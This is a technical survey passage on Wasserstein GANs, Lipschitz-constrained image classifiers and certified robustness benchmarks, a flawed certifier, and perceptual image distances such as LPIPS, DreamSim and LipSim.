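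This result counts less against the critic than it seems to, because both sets came from CIFAR-10. If they were random samples, the underlying distributions are identical, and the distance of 41.21 comes only from how the photographs were divided between the sets. A critic has to memorise individual photographs to reach that figure. A much lower estimate would be wrong for these two sets but closer to the distance between the distributions, which is zero. This objection mostly doesn't apply to another experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on points in a plane that form eight clusters, where a thousand samples are enough for an accurate W1. At the end of training, the exact distance was still 6.92 times the critic's corrected estimate, although both were small by then.

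The critic's activation functions explain some of the gap. Anil and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST, froze the generator and trained separate 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the W1 between its digits and the real ones. By the theorem, the gap of any 1-Lipschitz function is a lower bound on W1, so larger estimates are better. Their best ReLU networks gave 1.40, and networks that sort their activations in small groups gave 2.31. The exact value is unknown. On artificial distributions in 128 dimensions with a W1 of exactly 1, three-layer networks gave 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 when sorting in pairs and 1.00 when sorting each whole layer. A larger L would not help the ReLU critic, because the function it learns has the wrong shape.

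A poor estimate of W1 may still be good enough for training, since the generator uses only the critic's slope. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev tested this in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022) by constructing pairs of distributions for which they knew both W1 and the slope of the best critic. Most methods recovered slopes that pointed at least partly in the right direction, so following them could still reduce W1. They did not train GANs in this benchmark, and they say it is unclear how closely their distributions resemble real ones.

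### Better estimates, worse pictures

Minimising W1 does not seem to be what makes a GAN's images good, because a more accurate critic can produce worse ones. Mallasto and colleagues trained GANs on CelebA for 50,000 generator steps and computed the exact W1 between each real and generated batch during training. The c-transform's estimates followed the exact value much more closely than the gradient penalty's did. But the c-transform produced blurry faces that looked like averages of groups of faces, while the gradient penalty produced the best images.

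Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison at higher resolution with a stronger architecture and got the same result. In their runs, the gradient-penalty GAN's loss did not fall as the faces it generated improved, which contradicts the correlation between loss and image quality that *Wasserstein GAN* had reported for the original method.

They then measured how far different batches were, on average, from a fresh batch of real CelebA faces:

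| Batch compared with real faces | Average W1 |
|---|---|
| Another batch of real faces | 50.67 |
| Copies of the average face | 47.91 |
| Cluster centres | 39.44 |

A perfect generator, whose output is indistinguishable from real photographs, would have the largest loss of the three. The cluster centres come from geometric k-medians, which chooses k images to minimise the total ℓ2 distance from each real image to the nearest chosen one. Stanczuk and colleagues proved that no distribution concentrated on k images is closer to the dataset in W1, so a generator that can produce only one batch of k images would minimise this distance by outputting the blurred centres.

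To see why this happens, suppose real strokes are equally likely to appear in any of twenty columns. Two strokes in different columns are 6.32 apart. The average of all twenty positions is a faint grey band, which is √19 ≈ 4.36 from each of them. Two small batches of real strokes share few columns, so most pairs are 6.32 apart, and copies of the grey band score better. In batches of a thousand, nearly every stroke can be paired with one in the same column, so the real strokes score close to zero while the band still scores 4.36. Faces never repeat exactly, so no practical batch is large enough to provide such close matches for real faces.

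### Sample size, optimisation or the ground distance

Stanczuk and colleagues considered three explanations for the blur: the batches are too small, the critic is badly trained, or pixel distance is the wrong ground distance.

The error from using n samples shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Images have thousands of pixel values but vary in far fewer ways. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 and CelebA have about 20 dimensions. Halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples for a simple 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

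To reduce this problem, they used the Sinkhorn divergence, a modified W1 that favours spreading each image's weight over many partners. With strong spreading, 500 samples were enough to bring its value for two identical Gaussian distributions close to zero. But generators trained with this loss still produced blurry faces.

To rule out bad training as the cause, they removed the critic and computed the Sinkhorn divergence of each batch directly. The faces were again blurry and lacked variety, whether the spreading was weak or strong.

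They conjectured that pixel distance, the remaining explanation, is "fundamentally unsuited" to image data in generative models. In support, they show photographs that are closer in ℓ2 to an unrelated picture than to a slightly altered version of themselves. Their process of elimination is not conclusive, because weak spreading leaves the sampling problem in place and strong spreading turns W1 into a rather different distance. They also did not try another ground distance, which would have been the most direct test. The two-stroke example gives the conjecture some support, because the blurred set is closer than the shifted one even without sampling or training. It doesn't show how much of the blur in the faces has the same cause.

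### Critics that compare patches

In *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, Elnekave and Weiss (2025) computed W1 exactly instead of estimating it. They did this by giving the generator a fixed list of M random inputs, so that it could produce only M images to compare with the N training images. They proved that if M equals N or a multiple of it, the best generator copies the training images. If M is smaller than N, each generated image at any local minimum is a weighted average of at least N/M training images, so the blur follows directly from minimising W1.

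They trained such GANs on 1,000 images each of white squares, MNIST digits and small faces. With a fully connected critic, in which every unit can use every pixel, and M = 64, the output was blurry, and its W1 was nearly as low as that of images from an algorithm that minimises W1 directly. With M = N, the generator learned to copy the training images without direct access to them. Ordinary GAN training can therefore minimise W1 quite well, contrary to what the earlier experiments suggested, and the images look as the theorem predicts.

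Successful GANs have convolutional critics, which apply the same small computation to every patch of an image. If the critic averages its responses to the patches, the gap between its average outputs on real and generated images equals the gap between its average responses to real and generated patches. Elnekave and Weiss proved that training with such a critic minimises the W1 distance between the two collections of patches, regardless of where the patches occur in the image.

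Comparing patches reverses the ranking in the stroke example. If we cut every image into all its overlapping 3 × 3 patches, shifting a stroke by one column, well away from the border, leaves the collection of patches unchanged, so the shifted set is at distance 0. The blurred set contains half-bright strokes that no real patch has, so its distance is above 0. We still compare patches by pixel distance, but a patch's position in the image no longer affects the result.

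Many critics retain information about position instead of averaging over it. Elnekave and Weiss proved that training with these critics minimises an upper bound on the W1 between patches at each location. They tested this on 70,000 photographs of faces, using a distance related to W1 that takes less computation because it projects the patches onto random lines. Two kinds of GAN had average patch distances between 0.033 and 0.058. Minimising W1 directly produced blurred images with an average patch distance of 0.099, although their whole-image W1 was less than half that of a GAN with the same number of images. For comparison, photographs of animal faces had an average patch distance of 0.145.

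Elnekave and Weiss therefore agree with Stanczuk and colleagues that good GANs do not minimise W1 between whole images, but the two groups disagree about whether GANs minimise any Wasserstein distance. The patch account explains more of the evidence, but its proofs assume that critics process only small patches, which is an approximation for real networks.

### Lipschitz constraints without the distance

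Constraining the critic also seems to help when W1 isn't used in training. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN and an ordinary GAN on the eight clusters, using the provably 1-Lipschitz networks of Anil and colleagues as discriminators. Both did better than versions with ordinary discriminators, even though the ordinary GAN's objective isn't theoretically connected to Lipschitz functions. The experiment is small and doesn't involve images.

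Stanczuk and colleagues also cite a comparison by Lucic and colleagues, who trained seven kinds of GAN with 100 random settings each on four datasets, including MNIST. With the right settings, an ordinary GAN performed almost as well as a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. The early success of the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty may therefore owe more to well-chosen settings than to its loss.

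One proposed reason for constraining the critic is that an unconstrained discriminator can separate real from generated images by errors too small to see. Training the generator then corrects these errors without visibly improving the images. A bound on L prevents this. This use of the bound assumes much less about pixel distance than a certificate or W1 does, because images at a very small pixel distance must look alike, but larger distances need not rank images correctly.

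### The critic as a classifier

The critic can also serve as a classifier if the two sets are two classes, such as 4s and 9s, instead of real and generated images. The sign of its score f gives the class, and |f| is the certified radius. Béthune and colleagues define the mean certifiable robustness of a class as its average radius, counting the radius as negative when the answer is wrong. If 4s are labelled positive, their robustness is the average of f, and that of 9s is the average of −f. These two averages add up to the gap that the critic maximises. The optimal critic is therefore the 1-Lipschitz classifier with the highest mean certifiable robustness, and its combined robustness over the two classes equals the W1 between them.

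This classifier can be very inaccurate. Adding a constant to f does not change the gap, but it moves the decision boundary, and with a large enough constant every image gets the same label. Choosing the best constant does not always help. Béthune and colleagues proved that even when two classes do not overlap, every optimal critic can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%.

This can happen with points on a line, where class A has points at 0, 1.1, 2.2 and so on, and class B has points at 1, 2.1, 3.2 and so on. The matching with the smallest total distance joins each A to the next B, so an optimal critic must fall by exactly 1 between them. It can rise by at most 0.1 in the short gap before the next A. The score therefore falls overall along the line, while the correct label alternates. Any threshold labels most points on its left A and most points on its right B. With 100 pairs, at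 least 98 of the 200 points get the wrong label.

This happens because a few large radii can outweigh many small errors in a mean. Training at a low temperature τ has a similar effect, since Béthune and colleagues show that cross-entropy leads to the same critic as τ approaches zero. This fits the low accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network trained at τ = 0.25. Certified robust accuracy avoids the problem because each image counts as at most one correct answer, however large its radius.

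### Distances between learned features

For judging generated images, researchers have largely replaced pixels with features, the numbers that a trained network computes in its later layers. The best-known measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It runs both sets of images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of each set's features. The score is

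FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance (an average of squared ground distances) between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. Computing it does not require matching individual images, and it needs far fewer samples than W1 between images. However, two quite different sets have an FID of 0 if their features have the same mean and covariance. The score also depends on the features Inception learned from ImageNet, which may be of little use for handwritten digits.

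Stein and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements in 2023 and found that FID did not reflect how realistic people found images from diffusion models, which had by then overtaken GANs. They recommended using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Papers still report FID, partly to compare with older results, and no single metric has replaced it.

These scores are for evaluation. As future work, Stanczuk and colleagues proposed training a generator on a Wasserstein distance between features from VGG, an image classifier. The duality still holds, but the critic must then be 1-Lipschitz with respect to the distance between features.

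If the feature network has Lipschitz constant K in ℓ2, every matched pair of images is at most K times as far apart in features as in pixels, so the W1 distance between the two sets of features is at most K times the W1 distance between the two sets of images. For an ordinary network K can be very large, so a distance built on its features can be as fragile as the classifier that produced them.

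## What trained Lipschitz networks achieve on image benchmarks

Matching whole sets of images relies on large pixel distances, which often disagree with what people see, but a robustness certificate can rely on very small ones. Two photographs that differ by an invisible amount show the same thing, so if a classifier gives them different labels, at least one label is wrong. A network that isn't stable within a small pixel ball is therefore not robust, whatever distance one would ideally use. This is the best argument for building Lipschitz networks, and it doesn't require pixel distance to rank larger changes correctly. Stability within the ball is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since shifting an image by one pixel moves it far outside the ball.

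The other argument for Lipschitz networks is speed. Brau and colleagues point out that complete verification is too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. Randomized smoothing usually takes several thousand runs per image, whereas a Lipschitz network needs only one. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, measured about 8 milliseconds to certify one output once the Lipschitz bounds were known, regardless of network size. Other approaches took between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds on comparable networks. However, the method restricts which layers a network can use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the certificates are often smaller than those from smoothing.

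### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

LipNeXt, from January 2026, appears to have the highest published results for Lipschitz networks. Its optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. It has no convolutions or attention layers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with certificates at comparable radii. To combine information from neighbouring positions, LipNeXt shifts some of its features one position up, down, left or right, wrapping around at the edges. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that treats each feature separately and wraps around in this way preserves all ℓ2 distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

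The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with two earlier Lipschitz networks, AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). Some were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
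| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The accuracy of 92.7% almost matches the 93.0% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reached in the *LiST* experiments, although the ResNet-18 was much smaller and was trained without generated images. So a Lipschitz constraint no longer has to reduce accuracy much on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy still falls quickly as the radius grows, and at 108/255 the best LipNeXt network's is only about seven percentage points above what AOL achieved without generated images.

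When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt network is more accurate than the smaller one but is certified on fewer images at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training data raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network by 6.0 percentage points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest.

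The largest LipNeXt network for ImageNet has two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues trained it separately for two test radii, choosing the training radius to suit each. The network trained for a radius of 36/255 reached 57.0% accuracy, with 41.2% of images both correct and certified at that radius. The one trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% accuracy, with 22.4% correct and certified.

Hu and colleagues put LipNeXt's improvement over earlier work at 8 points for radius 1 and 3 points for radius 36/255. The smaller gain shrinks to half a point if BRONet uses generated images. BRONet, which had 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% without them and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt used no generated images here, so it might still improve with them. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times wider. Doubling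 the depth from 64 to 128 layers gave no further gain.

### What the radii amount to in pixels

A radius of 36/255 means that the squared changes, in grey levels, add up to at most 36² = 1,296. The table shows the two extreme ways of using up a radius for ImageNet pictures at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Values per image | Spread evenly over all values | Concentrated |
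|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 3,072 | 0.65 of a grey level | One colour value changes by 36 levels |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 3,072 | 1.9 levels | One colour value changes by 108 levels |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 150,528 | 0.09 of a level | One colour value changes by 36 levels |
| ImageNet, 1 | 150,528 | 0.66 of a level | One colour value changes by all 255 levels |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 784 | 14 levels | Two pixels flip completely and a third changes by 70% |

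Image files store whole grey levels, so they can't record a uniform change of 0.65 of a level. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 photograph by one level gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.217, which is outside the ball of radius 36/255 (0.141). On ImageNet, the same change gives a distance of 1.52, which is outside the ball of radius 1. Turning a single black pixel white also falls outside that ball, because it changes three colour values by their full range, for a distance of 1.73.

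Balls this small are very unlikely to contain a change of class. Almost all CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, more than thirty times the radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, the changes that made people choose a different category about 90% of the time had an ℓ2 distance of up to 30. There must be exceptions among pictures that people already find ambiguous, but nobody could see the difference between such a picture and another one in its ball. If a network classifies a photograph correctly, its certificate is therefore very unlikely to cover an image for which that answer is wrong. The main weakness of these certificates is that they cover only very small changes.

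MNIST at a radius of 1.58 is different, because a change of that size might be enough to close the top of a 4, and the labelling experiments did not test it.

Even so, keeping the same answer within these small balls isn't trivial for ordinary networks. In Brau and colleagues' example, the ResNet-56 lost its margin within a distance of about 0.07, which is equivalent to changing roughly 320 of the 3,072 colour values by one grey level. The constrained network's certified radius of about 0.24 covers brightening the whole picture by one level. A system that changes its answer after such an adjustment has a real defect, and the constrained network provably doesn't have it for that image.

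### Why more data helps

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 isn't close to 100%, even though the balls are small and people handle them without trouble. Prach and Lampert attribute this to the limited amount of training data. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with more passes through the smaller ones to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while more computation alone helped much less. The gains from more data should shrink as accuracy nears its maximum, as they already do on MNIST.

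They also ruled out two other explanations, at least for CIFAR-10. A 1-Lipschitz network could fit the training images with almost perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 1, so it was expressive enough to classify those images robustly. And a single architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy depending on the training loss, so the special layers don't prevent a network from generalising.

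Principal components are directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. In another experiment directly relevant to pixel distance, Prach and Lampert removed the first 512 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components. The rest held only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them still classified about 85% of the test images correctly. A network using only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, reached 39% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. A network using only the first 16, which hold 72% of the variance, reached just 43%.

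Prach and Lampert then kept only the first 16 components and everything after the first 512. An ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, but robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy. Ordinary networks therefore get much of their information about the class from directions in which the images differ very little in ℓ2. A network that must ignore every change up to a certain size can't use differences smaller than that, so it has to learn from larger patterns, which seem to require more examples. Prach and Lampert take human vision as evidence that such patterns are sufficient, since people are accurate and unaffected by small changes.

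### When the bound is wrong

All these figures depend on L being no larger than claimed. Tobler and colleagues showed that the reference code for GloRo, a well-known method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks, can badly underestimate L. They trained an ordinary MNIST network with no protection, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's true L stays practically the same. But the code made a rescaling error when a layer had very small weights, and after enough repetitions it computed a tiny L.

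As a result, the code reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test images, so most of the certificates were false. Somebody could publish such a network, and other people's software would wrongly certify it as robust. A separate error made the code certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the smallest change can break a tie.

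The method would have been unsound even without the errors, because it used power iteration, the standard estimate, which approaches each layer's constant from below. Power iteration starts with some vector and repeatedly turns it towards the direction of greatest stretch. For the map diag(3, 0.5), whose constant is 3, starting from (1, 1) gives an estimate of 2.15, which rises to 2.9989 after one step. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which starts from the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries. This is never less than the true constant, and here it is 3.04. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose squares the constant, so repeating the calculation on the product and taking another square root gives a new bound, 3.0006. Each further step brings the bound closer to 3 from above.

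They wrote this certifier in Dafny, a language that checks a proof along with the code, and used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On a normally trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old code. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 0.22 percentage points. The old code's figures were about right for normally trained networks, and the danger lay in networks built to make it produce false certificates. The verified certifier works only for simple networks of fully connected ReLU layers without added constants. On CIFAR-10, its network had a certified robust accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, less than half that of the best LipNeXt network.

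Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision numbers, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant L depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Each block multiplies by three matrices that are supposed to be exactly orthogonal, so a network of 32 blocks has 96 such multiplications. If each one stretched distances by 0.1%, L could be 1.10 instead of 1, and every certified radius would be 10% too large. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a formally checked bound for a network of this size would settle whether it does.

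### When training misses the bound

Some methods only encourage a small L. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, 16 for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10. The classifier compares this list with the lists for ten stored images, one per class, and chooses the class of the closest. If the list can move by a distance e without changing the answer, and the network has constant L, then the image can move by e/L without changing the answer. This guarantee requires a true upper bound on L.

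During training, Khan and colleagues add random noise to each image and penalise the network if its output moves by more than 0.032 times the size of the noise. After training, the network still broke this limit on 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. The average ratio of output change to input change was 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10. The actual Lipschitz constants are probably much larger, because the steepest direction determines L and random noise rarely points that way. Khan and colleagues say that e/L isn't a certified radius here and that their robustness results are only empirical.

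A tenfold stronger penalty reduced the violations to 4% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 66% to 31% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A smaller target for L isn't necessarily better, because it also brings the output lists closer together, so e shrinks along with L.

The method improved resistance to attack on MNIST. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.20, the classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while the versions without the Lipschitz penalty fell to nearly zero. Khan and colleagues suggest that the classifier fails only where a person might no longer recognise the digit, but they didn't ask anyone to label the altered digits. Their claim looks too generous, because in the earlier labelling experiments most digits kept their human label even at a limit of 0.3, although the changes were designed to mislead people.

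They also say that Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful, so they compare images through a network. But their theorem converts a distance between outputs back into a Euclidean distance between images, so even a true bound would have given a guarantee in terms of the distance they wanted to avoid.

### Certificates and security

A valid certificate can still mislead its user. The certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class, but Cullen and colleagues observe that papers usually describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. These distances are the same only if the image is unaltered and the prediction is correct. Unlike a researcher working with a test set, a user generally doesn't know whether both conditions hold.

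Suppose a photograph of a cat lies 0.20 from the boundary where the network's answer changes to "dog", and an attacker moves it 0.36 straight across that boundary. The altered image is 0.16 past the boundary, so the network could certify the answer "dog" at a radius of 0.141. If the attack is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about 1.7 grey levels, so a person would still see an unaltered cat. The nearest image to the altered one that the network labels differently is one it correctly calls a cat.

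Certificates can help an attacker, because they reveal a region that the attacker need not search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They worry more that operators who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other protections, although pixel certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts.

The argument is weaker when something limits the attacker. If nobody can change an image by more than 36/255 (about 0.141), a certificate of that size on the received image proves that the original had the same predicted label. The attack in the example exceeded that limit, and real attackers have no reason to stay within it, since larger changes are still invisible. The certificate is valid for the network, but it provides security only if something other than the network enforces the limit.

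### Do constrained networks give better explanations?

Some researchers also value Lipschitz networks because their decisions seem easier to interpret. A common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which marks each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the score. For ordinary networks, these maps often look like noise.

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) examined the saliency maps of 1-Lipschitz networks trained on a modified Wasserstein loss. The basic loss can produce inaccurate classifiers, so they added a penalty for every image whose score isn't on the correct side of the decision threshold by a chosen amount. On ImageNet, such a network reached 67% accuracy, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for an ordinary network.

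Serrurier and colleagues measured how well networks agree with people about which parts of a picture matter. They used ClickMe, a dataset recording which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures people consider important. For each picture, they ranked the pixels by importance to the network and by importance to people, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They then averaged the correlations over the pictures and divided the result by the average agreement between people. The 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher than all of the more than 100 networks in an earlier study, including one trained specifically to match human importance maps.

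Another test measured whether the maps reflect what the network uses. It replaces groups of pixels with noise and correlates the drop in the score with the importance the map gave those pixels. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. On photographs of cats and dogs, the difference was small, at 0.091 against 0.080. The constrained networks' maps also changed less between similar images on every dataset.

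These results are good evidence that the combined changes give cleaner maps, but they don't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint, because the constrained networks also used a different loss and different activations and had no batch normalisation. A network and a person can also both rely on a cat's face but use different features of it, so agreement on which regions matter is weaker than agreement on what is in them.

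Serrurier and colleagues explain the clean maps through optimal transport, the matching problem behind the Wasserstein distance. They proved that, for the best possible function under their loss, the gradient at an image lies along the straight line to the image it is matched with in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart, the score at each image also equals its signed distance to the decision boundary, so the smallest attack is a step towards a member of the other class. Trained networks only approximate the best function, but in their examples, following the gradient turned a 0 into a 5 and closed a smiling mouth. The results were less clear on ImageNet, perhaps because it has 1,000 classes to match.

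The matching that assigns each image its partner depends on the chosen pixel distance, so that distance partly determines the explanation. Suppose one class contains only the white stroke and the other only the same stroke moved one column to the right. In ℓ2, the gradient of the best function marks all forty pixels of the two strokes equally. Following it fades one stroke out and the other in, whereas a person would say that the stroke moved. In ℓ∞, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the classes is 1. A function that depends on only one pixel of the original stroke achieves that gap, and its saliency map would be a single dot.

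## Image distances other than pixel norms

Pixel distance is the weak point in many of these results, so an obvious remedy is to keep the Lipschitz condition and change the distance between images, which the theory allows. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example by checking a finite grid of altered images and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the images between grid points. They use pixel norms, but note that their results hold for any distance metric and could be adapted to structural similarity (SSIM). The hard part is finding a distance that matches human judgement better than ℓ2 and still lets us compute a useful bound.

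### Distances learned from human judgements

Most replacements for pixel norms compare the features that a trained network computes from each image. The best known is LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It runs two image patches through a classifier such as AlexNet and takes the features from five layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales each patch's feature vector to unit length, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and computes the squared ℓ2 distance between the two vectors. It then averages these distances over positions and adds up the averages from all the layers.

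To fit the weights and test the result, researchers showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and errors made by image-processing networks. For each comparison, a distance's score is the share of people who chose the version with the smaller distance to the original. If four out of five people chose that version, the score is 80%.

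In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare whole pictures. They used an image generator to make sets of three pictures of the same kind of thing, differing in pose, colour or layout, and asked which of two was more like the third. Over ten rounds of voting, they dropped every set on which people disagreed, leaving 20,019 of the 100,000 sets. To build their distance, also called DreamSim, they combined the features of three large vision models and adjusted a small share of the models' weights to fit the votes.

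| Distance | Distorted patches | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| ℓ2 | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| DreamSim | – | 96.2% |
| Another person | 73.9% | 100%, by selection |

On the patches, LPIPS scores about 20 points above chance and ℓ2 13, compared with 24 for a person. On the generated pictures, ℓ2 scores barely above chance. DreamSim's impressive 96.2% applies only to comparisons on which everyone agreed, about a fifth of those that Fu and colleagues started with.

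A single L requires distances to be comparable between pictures. Asking people which of two images is closer to a third does not test this. Zhang, Isola and colleagues partly tested it by briefly showing people pairs of patches and asking whether the two were identical. A good distance should be small for the pairs that people confuse, whatever the patches show. Distances that did well at predicting which image people would choose as closer also tended to do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.93.

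Images that look similar can still have different labels. Of the changes that Fu and colleagues tried, flipping the reference picture affected DreamSim's choices least. That may be sensible for photographs of animals, but flipping a "b" turns it into a "d" or a "p". Fitting the features to the votes also reduced their agreement with another dataset, in which people judged which kinds of object are alike.

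### A certificate in feature distance

Let φ(x) be the features of image x, and let d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖. The square root of LPIPS has this form. If a classifier computes its scores as h(φ(x)), and h has Lipschitz constant L, then the scores of two images differ by at most L·d(x, x'). The margin theorem therefore gives a certified radius of margin/(√2·L), measured in d.

The derivation uses no property of φ, so it holds even when φ is useless. For example, if φ(x) is the vector of scores from any fragile classifier and h returns it unchanged, then L is 1 and every image with a single top-scoring class gets a certificate. But d is then the distance between the classifier's scores for two images, so the certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change unless the scores do.

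A more sensible φ can still be as fragile as any other network. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2024) looked for changes of ℓ2 size 1 that moved DreamSim's features as far as possible. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the average DreamSim distance between the original and altered pictures reached about 0.6, as large as the distance between some pictures of quite different things. A certificate in DreamSim distance might therefore not cover even a change of that ℓ2 size, which can be invisible in such pictures.

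A feature distance can also be too small between images that look different to people. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) describes tests with pairs of images that a network represents almost identically. People saw one image and had to pick out the other from two options. For four CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, they picked correctly between 39% and 99% of the time. For the worst of these networks, d can be close to zero between images that people see as different, and a certificate would cover both.

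Using d to check an unrelated classifier does not help much either. If φ gives two images the same features and the classifier gives them different scores, the classifier's Lipschitz constant L under d is infinite. In practice, one has to build the classifier on φ, so part of the network being tested defines the distance used to test it.

### Making the features 1-Lipschitz

If φ is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the distance d is never larger than the pixel distance, so images that differ only slightly in pixel distance are also close in d. Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim on this idea. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network on ImageNet images, without labels, to imitate the features of DreamSim, and then tuned it on the votes that Fu and colleagues collected.

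LipSim scales each image's feature vector down to norm 1. This never increases the distance between two vectors whose norms are at least 1. Scaling up a shorter vector could increase the distance, so LipSim gives no answer when a vector's norm is below 1. This did not happen on the test images.

The distance between two pictures is 1 − φ(x)·φ(x'), where the dot stands for multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. If picture A is closer to x than picture B, its lead is φ(x)·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Moving x by r in ℓ2 moves φ(x) by at most r, so the lead changes by at most r·‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖. This gives

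certified radius = lead / ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖.

With distances of 0.10 and 0.30 and features 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.20/0.8 = 0.25. Bounding the two distances separately would give only 0.10.

| | Agreement with people | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | – | – | – |
| LipSim, training margin 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
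| LipSim, training margin 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

LipSim disagrees with people substantially more often than DreamSim does, between 14% and 17% of the time rather than about 4%, though it remains far better than ℓ2. It is also much harder to attack. Changing the reference picture by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 reduced DreamSim's agreement with people to 46.3%, but LipSim's only from 85.6% to 82.9%. At a distance of 2, DreamSim's agreement fell to 0.9% and LipSim's to 72.2%. The certified robustness is much weaker than these results, probably because the bounds are loose. LipSim predates LipNeXt and the other large Lipschitz networks of 2025 and 2026, so a newer version could well do better.

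LipSim still relies on pixel distance, because its certified radii are ℓ2 radii. Like any 1-Lipschitz network, it can also fail to detect a small change that matters, such as closing the top of a 4.

### Counting moved ink

A distance can also account for position without a trained network. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat an image as ink spread over a grid and rescale it to a total of 1. The distance between two images is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where work is the amount of ink moved times the number of pixels it travels. This is the same Wasserstein-1 distance that researchers use to compare sets of images, applied here to the ink in two individual images.

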